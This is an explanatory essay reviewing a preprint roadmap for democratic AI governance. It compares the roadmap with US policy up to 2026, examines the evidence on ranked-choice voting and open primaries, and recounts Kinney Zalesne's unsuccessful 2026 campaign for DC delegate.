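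By 2026 Americans were debating whether industry should fund oversight of the most powerful AI models too. One template is FINRA, through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* compares the idea to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when companies paid the agencies that rated their debt. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, would allow government-accredited private verifiers but leave every binding penalty to the government. The roadmap's board is safer than an industry-funded regulator for advanced models, because certifying a low-risk tool too leniently should do limited damage.

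### Misuse, research and public service

To counter misuse, Allen and colleagues want more transparency about how people abuse AI, better security testing, and international sharing of information about incidents. They also want to limit the production of synthetic content such as deepfakes and to develop tools that identify it or prove that a recording is authentic. Proving authenticity is probably the more realistic aim, because a camera maker can attach a digital signature to a genuine photograph, while a forger using an open model has no reason to label a fake.

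Trump's June order addresses some of these issues. It creates a clearinghouse for agencies, AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure to find and repair software flaws together, and tells the attorney general to prioritize prosecuting AI-assisted hacking. It has no measures on deepfakes. On sharing information, OpenAI reported the July accident to European regulators, but the Institute for Law & AI notes doubts about whether American state laws are ready for such events.

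Allen and colleagues also think governments pay too much attention to AI's risks compared with its benefits. They want governments to fund useful things that companies may have little reason to develop. Their examples include personalized education, tools that help readers judge suspicious claims, and drug research. The Genesis Mission, which focuses on science, energy and national security, serves drug research better than the other two.

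To staff this work, the preprint recommends that AI teams in public agencies always include members with training in ethics, and that universities with many technical graduates create an expectation that those graduates will do national service at some point in their careers. It doesn't explain who would pay for the service or what would happen to graduates who declined. The closest federal program is the US Tech Force, which in December 2025 began recruiting technologists for two-year government jobs. Trump's June order expands the program's hiring of cybersecurity specialists but doesn't provide for hiring ethicists.

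### International agreements and open models

Allen and colleagues want an international group that can set and enforce standards for AI. It would begin with countries committing not to be the first to use generative AI models against civilians or digital infrastructure, and not to permit "unregulated release to open source".

One model is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons. In the roadmap's version, countries that made the no-first-use pledge would keep control over AI within their own borders. The comparison has limits, because inspectors can measure uranium but can't easily verify a pledge about software. A government that broke the pledge could also deny responsibility for the attack.

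*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2025) proposes rules that are easier to check. They are based on computing power and would require advance approval and reports on how data centers are used. An international agency would then monitor each country's system. Large data centers are hard to hide, so the agency's inspectors would at least know where to begin inspecting.

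The preprint's other model is the Financial Action Task Force, which sets international policy against money laundering. Co-author Shlomit Wagman used to run Israel's anti-money-laundering authority. Governments review one another's laws, and the task force publishes lists of countries that fall short. Banks become wary of those countries, which gives the governments there a reason to improve. This looks like the better model for AI because it can work without a new treaty or inspectors at every site. An AI version would still need a comparable penalty, perhaps restricted access to advanced chips.

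None of this exists yet. Governments held a summit on AI safety in Britain in 2023, but CSIS describes a marked change in international meetings since then. The United States and Britain refused to sign the declaration at the Paris summit in February 2025. Later that year the United Nations created a scientific panel on AI and a regular dialogue among governments, neither of which can enforce rules. Biden and China's president, Xi Jinping, agreed in 2024 that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons, a much narrower commitment than the roadmap proposes.

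The commitment on open models also conflicts with the roadmap's pluralism, because open models give more people power, even though they also spread danger. Once people have downloaded a model, its developer can't recall it or stop them from removing its safeguards. Allen and colleagues describe open models mainly in terms of source code, but releasing the weights is more dangerous. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and they let others run and alter it.

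The Roadmap acknowledges the opposing view that openness improves safety, citing a joint statement published by Mozilla. Its use of the word "unregulated" also leaves room for a compromise. A regulator could allow the open release of ordinary models and hold back only those that exceed a threshold for dangerous abilities. That would preserve pluralism for most uses but give it up for the most capable models, where a few companies have the most power. The case for public computing and anti-monopoly rules would then be even stronger.

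Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 instead encourages open models, partly so that other countries will build on American technology. Chinese companies such as DeepSeek also publish open models, so a limit on such models that only the United States adopted would have little effect.

### Company boards and citizen assemblies

Allen and colleagues wrote soon after OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023. Employees and investors revolted, Altman returned within days, and most of the board left. The authors took this as evidence that an AI lab will struggle to serve both a public mission and private investors. They suggest strictly limiting investment, setting firm rules about intellectual property, and using tax law to hold nonprofits to their missions. They would also try putting members of the public on boards.

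In October 2025, OpenAI reorganized its business as a public benefit corporation, which must consider the public interest along with profit. The nonprofit kept about a quarter of the shares and the right to appoint the directors. The attorneys general of California and Delaware had used their authority over charities to obtain conditions on safety and control, which suggests that nonprofit law can have some force, as Allen and colleagues hoped. But the nonprofit and the corporation at first had almost the same directors, so the nonprofit's independence is questionable.

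The preprint also proposes that companies routinely use citizen assemblies, in which ordinary people study and discuss an issue before making recommendations. There was a small precedent in 2023, when Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, the nonprofit on whose board Zalesne sits, asked about 1,000 Americans to suggest and vote on principles for a chatbot. Anthropic trained an experimental model on the results, but the participants had no say over the company's other decisions.

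California has passed a law meant to make Engaged California, its public deliberation program, permanent. The Ash Center describes it as the first such program run by an American state. The program lets residents advise their government, but AI companies can still choose whether to consult the public.

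## Election reform, civic institutions and Zalesne's 2026 campaign

Most of the roadmap's proposals would move decisions about AI from companies to public agencies. Allen and colleagues argue that this would give people more say over technology only if the public can direct the agencies. The sixth task, strengthening democratic steering capacity, therefore covers elections, civic education and the ways officials hear from the public.

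Voters influence federal regulators only indirectly, by electing the president, who appoints agency heads, and Congress, which funds the agencies and questions their heads. The preprint suggests trying new voting methods in states and cities. City councils have no authority over federal regulators, but states run elections to Congress, and Maine and Alaska have used ranked ballots for them. A state reform can therefore change how some of the people who would oversee AI are elected.

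### How ranked ballots could discourage attacks

Allen and colleagues worry about "toxic campaign content". When two candidates compete, each can gain by making voters dislike the other, without offering voters anything. Generative AI makes this easier, because a small team can now produce fake recordings and thousands of hostile posts. The preprint recommends changing the incentive through ranked-choice or approval voting and nonpartisan primaries.

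In ranked-choice voting, people list candidates in order of preference. If nobody has a majority of first choices, officials eliminate the candidate in last place and pass each of that candidate's ballots to the next choice marked on it. They repeat this until someone has a majority of the ballots still in the count. Suppose 100 people vote in a race among Avery, Blake and Casey:

| | First choices | Ballots from Casey | Final count |
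|---|---|---|---|
| Avery | 42 | +5 | 47 |
| Blake | 35 | +15 | 50 |
| Casey | 23 | | out |
| No further choice | | 3 | 3 |

Avery would win an ordinary election with 42 votes, but under ranked-choice voting Blake wins by 50 to 47, because most of Casey's supporters prefer Blake to Avery. Three of Casey's supporters ranked nobody else, so their ballots aren't counted in the final round, and Blake has a majority of the remaining 97.

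If Blake had spread a fake video of Casey, and four of those 15 voters had left Blake off their ballots in disgust, Avery would have won by 47 to 46. Blake therefore had a reason not to attack Casey, and perhaps to praise some of Casey's ideas.

Blake had much less reason to avoid attacking Avery, because Avery was certain to reach the final count and the second choices of Avery's supporters would never be counted. An attack on Avery could hurt Blake only if it also offended Casey's supporters. Ranked ballots should therefore encourage civility most when several candidates have a chance, and least when there are two clear leaders.

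Approval voting might do better in that case. Voters mark every candidate they find acceptable, and the candidate with the most marks wins, so Blake would want marks from Avery's supporters too. Some of those supporters would still mark only Avery to avoid helping a rival.

Nonpartisan primaries are meant for places where one party nearly always wins. In those places, the party's primary effectively decides the seat, so candidates need to please only the people who vote in it. If all the candidates run in one primary open to every voter, they also have a reason to appeal to the other party's supporters.

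In the preprint, Allen and colleagues recommend adopting these reforms without citing any study of their effects. Yet they also write that political scientists should keep studying the reforms, and claim only that they "might" discourage negative campaigning, encourage coalitions and make elections cheaper. They suggest that the reforms might also reduce the damage from bots and other bad actors. This is less plausible, since a foreign government or an anonymous group isn't seeking second-choice votes and loses nothing by offending people.

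A new ballot also would not limit what technology companies and their investors spend on elections. In 2025, AI investors and executives launched Leading the Future, a political fund with more than $100 million in commitments, to support candidates who favor light regulation. The preprint mentions undisclosed campaign money as a problem but makes no recommendation about it, which is a large omission for a task that aims to protect lawmaking from capture by technology companies.

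### Evidence on civility and polarization

Research gives the civility argument some support. The political scientists Todd Donovan, Caroline Tolbert and Kellen Gracey surveyed voters after local elections in 2013, in cities that used ranked ballots and in similar cities that did not. People in the ranked-choice cities were more satisfied with how the candidates had behaved and less likely to say that candidates often criticized one another. But the survey measured voters' impressions, and cities that adopt ranked ballots may already have had friendlier politics.

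The economist Eamon McGinn avoided some of these problems by studying what candidates said. He compared the wording of mayoral debates before and after cities adopted ranked ballots, using cities that kept their old system as a control. Debates became more civil where the system changed. However, candidates are most careful in televised debates, and the roadmap focuses more on anonymous posts and faked videos.

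The evidence on whether open primaries reduce polarization is mixed. In 2014 Eric McGhee and four colleagues compared about two decades of state legislators' voting records under different primary rules. They found that opening primaries to more voters had little effect on how extreme the winners were. Christian Grose later found that members of Congress elected through top-two primaries, in which all candidates run together and two advance, were somewhat more moderate than those from closed party primaries. The results may differ because letting independents into a party's primary changes less than abolishing it. Neither finding is strong enough to show that primary reform would reliably lead to better AI laws.

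### Civic education and digital tools

Allen and colleagues also want citizens to get better at arguing about technology with people they disagree with. They call the attitude this requires "civic friendship", a term from Allen's earlier work, and recommend that Congress pass the Civics Secures Democracy Act. This bipartisan bill, which had not passed when the preprint appeared, would fund grants for history and civics teaching. Allen and colleagues would add money for lessons on new technology and for groups that design teaching frameworks. Their example of such a framework is Educating for American Democracy, and they should have mentioned that Allen helped lead that project.

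Civics lessons take years to have an effect. A student who was 14 when the preprint came out will first vote for president in 2028, after many important decisions about AI have been made. The Allen Lab for Democracy Renovation now promotes civic learning for adults as well as students, connecting schools with universities and adult programs.

Digital tools could have effects sooner. The preprint mentions Pol.is, a website where people post short statements about an issue and vote to agree, disagree or pass on other people's statements. Users can't reply to one another directly, which removes much of the incentive to pick fights. Software then groups people who vote alike and identifies statements with support across the groups. This lets politicians see where opponents agree, which is often hard to see in an ordinary comment section.

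In Taiwan, volunteers and officials used Pol.is in a process called vTaiwan, whose best-known subject was the ride-hailing company Uber. Supporters and critics of Uber agreed on matters such as insurance and passenger safety, and the government drew on these points in writing its 2016 rules. But the government was not obliged to follow vTaiwan's conclusions, and because participants chose to join, they didn't necessarily represent the public. Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project also used Pol.is for their 2023 exercise on chatbot principles.

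Someone could also use AI to run thousands of convincing fake participants and create a false appearance of agreement. One remedy is a digital identity that lets people prove they are real residents without revealing who they are. Allen Lab fellow Yen-Lin Huang has written a case study of Taiwan's experiments with such identities.

Much of the lab's other recent work is about local government. It has started a Digital Civic Infrastructure Initiative to help governments use technology democratically and published advice on Massachusetts's open meeting law, which predates many of the tools officials now use to communicate. Another fellow, Hillary Lehr, reported in late October 2026 on how campaigns and voters were using AI in the midterms. The Ash Center lists a free course that teaches public officials to run consultations using AI.

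These projects follow the preprint's second recommendation on this task, that governments and philanthropists pay for digital tools that improve representation. They are small compared with the problem the task is meant to solve. A clearer town budget helps residents question their council, but it gives them no influence over an AI company or a federal agency.

### How voters have treated the reforms

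Voters have mostly rejected the election reforms the roadmap recommends. In November 2024, measures that combined all-party primaries with ranked-choice voting failed in Colorado, Idaho and Nevada. Oregon rejected ranked-choice voting, and Montana and South Dakota rejected all-party primaries. Missouri banned ranked-choice voting for most elections. Alaska, which already had both reforms, kept them by fewer than 1,000 votes.

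Massachusetts voted on all-party primaries in November 2026. Ruiz-Macias (2026), in *How Massachusetts Voters Decided on Nine Ballot Questions*, reports that Allen "spearheaded" the effort and that 61 percent of voters opposed the measure. It would have replaced party primaries with a single primary from which the top two candidates advanced (CommonWealth Beacon, *Question 3*, 2026). Supporters said it would bring competition to a state where many legislators run unopposed. Opponents feared that grassroots candidates would have less chance of winning.

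Voters seem to have rejected this particular change rather than democratic reform in general. On the same day, according to Ruiz-Macias, more than 86 percent voted to open the legislature's and governor's records to the public, and 56 percent approved voter registration on Election Day. The defeated measure was also only part of what the roadmap recommends, since it didn't include ranked ballots. In a top-two primary without them, a party whose supporters split among many candidates can end up with nobody in the general election. Massachusetts voters had rejected ranked-choice voting in 2020, by about 55 to 45 percent.

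Washington, D.C., was the main exception in 2024. Almost 73 percent of its voters approved Initiative 83, which introduced ranked ballots and let independents vote in party primaries, according to The Wash's *DC passes Initiative 83 bringing ranked choice voting and semi-open primaries* (2024). Opponents then went to court and urged the D.C. Council not to pay for the changes. In July 2025 the council voted 8 to 4 to fund the ranked ballots but not the opening of the primaries, according to FairVote's *DC Council votes to fund ranked choice voting implementation in nation’s capital* (2025). It agreed to fund the primaries change the following year, which gave 85,000 registered independents the right to vote in them, according to Griffiths's *Independent Voters Win! DC Council Votes to Fund Semi-Open Primaries*.

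The city first used ranked ballots in the June 16, 2026 primary. In a survey of 542 voters around that date, 78 percent called the ballot simple and 74 percent supported being able to rank candidates, according to FairVote's *Poll* (2026). FairVote campaigns for ranked-choice voting, but the polling company SurveyUSA did the survey, and the results are similar to those of the 2024 vote.

### Zalesne's campaign for delegate

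Zalesne was on those ballots. She had filed in July 2025 to challenge Eleanor Holmes Norton, then 88, who had been the District's delegate since 1991. The delegate can introduce bills, speak in the House and vote in committee, but can't vote on a bill's final passage. Much of the job is persuading Congress not to override the city's laws. Washingtonian pointed out at the start of the campaign that Zalesne had more national experience than local recognition, and her low local profile became a serious weakness.

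Norton announced her retirement in January 2026, and two members of the D.C. Council, Robert White and Brooke Pinto, became the favorites. Zalesne raised money well and had about $753,000 by the end of March, compared with White's $414,000. But White had worked for Norton and had represented the whole city for almost a decade. "People around the city know my name and know my work," he said in NOTUS's *Robert White Set to Be D.C.’s Congressional Delegate After Contentious Race*. In a poll in mid-May, White had 38 percent and Zalesne had 4.

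Zalesne finished third of five:

| Candidate | First choices | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Robert White | 86,871 | 63.6% |
| Brooke Pinto | 28,550 | 20.9% |
| Kinney Zalesne | 10,666 | 7.8% |
| Trent Holbrook | 6,100 | 4.5% |
| Greg Jaczko | 3,936 | 2.9% |

White won a majority of first choices, so the count ended after one round. Even if every ballot for Zalesne, Holbrook and Jaczko had transferred to Pinto, she would have had 49,252 votes, still far behind White. Zalesne called White to concede and offered to help him. White won the seat in November with 87 percent of the vote.

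Ranked ballots did not prevent negative campaigning in this race. NOTUS describes the contest as "exceedingly personal", although the candidates agreed on most policies. White and Pinto each criticized the other for taking money from people who had also given to Trump. In April, Pinto posted a 67-page file on White that included his address, photographs of his home and details about his family. Such attacks are what we would expect between two clear leaders, based on the Avery and Blake example, but a single race can't show whether the campaign would have been better or worse under the old rules.

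Other contests that day came closer to producing the alliances between candidates that Allen and colleagues hoped for. Oye Owolewa won the nomination for an at-large council seat with 50.8 percent after eight rounds, according to The 51st's *Here are the 2026 Democratic primary results* (2026), after leading the early count with about a third of first choices. In that contest and two others, rivals asked their supporters to rank one another. FairVote's *Analyzing Washington, DC’s primary results* uses the anonymized ballots to check whether voters did so, and finds mixed evidence. In the special election for another council seat, Doni Crawford and Jacque Patterson were each the most common second choice of the other's supporters. In Ward 1, Rashida Brown endorsed Miguel Trindade Deramo, but slightly more of her supporters gave their second choice to Aparna Raj, the eventual winner.

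AI had a small place in Zalesne's campaign. When WTOP News asked for her top three priorities, she named protecting the District's self-government, winning statehood and making the city more affordable. She proposed a "Capital Caucus" of members from the District, Maryland and Virginia, and hoped to find Republicans willing to make a "grand bargain" on statehood. These priorities suited the office, and the first two are connected to the roadmap. District residents pay federal taxes but have no voting member of Congress, so they lack one of the positive liberties that Allen wants to protect.

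Technology was the last of six subjects on *Kinney on the Issues*, the issues page of her campaign, Kinney for DC. The campaign predicted that AI would "change every job in the economy", from truck driving to medicine, and said officials must support innovation and competition while also demanding that technology "work for people, not the other way around". This is a short version of the roadmap's idea of human flourishing.

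The page cites her experience at Microsoft and Harvard as her qualification for striking that balance. It calls her "a leader" of the Harvard team, a grander term than the preprint's "member". It doesn't mention licensing, public computing power or any other proposal from the roadmap, though as delegate she could have introduced a bill on any of them.
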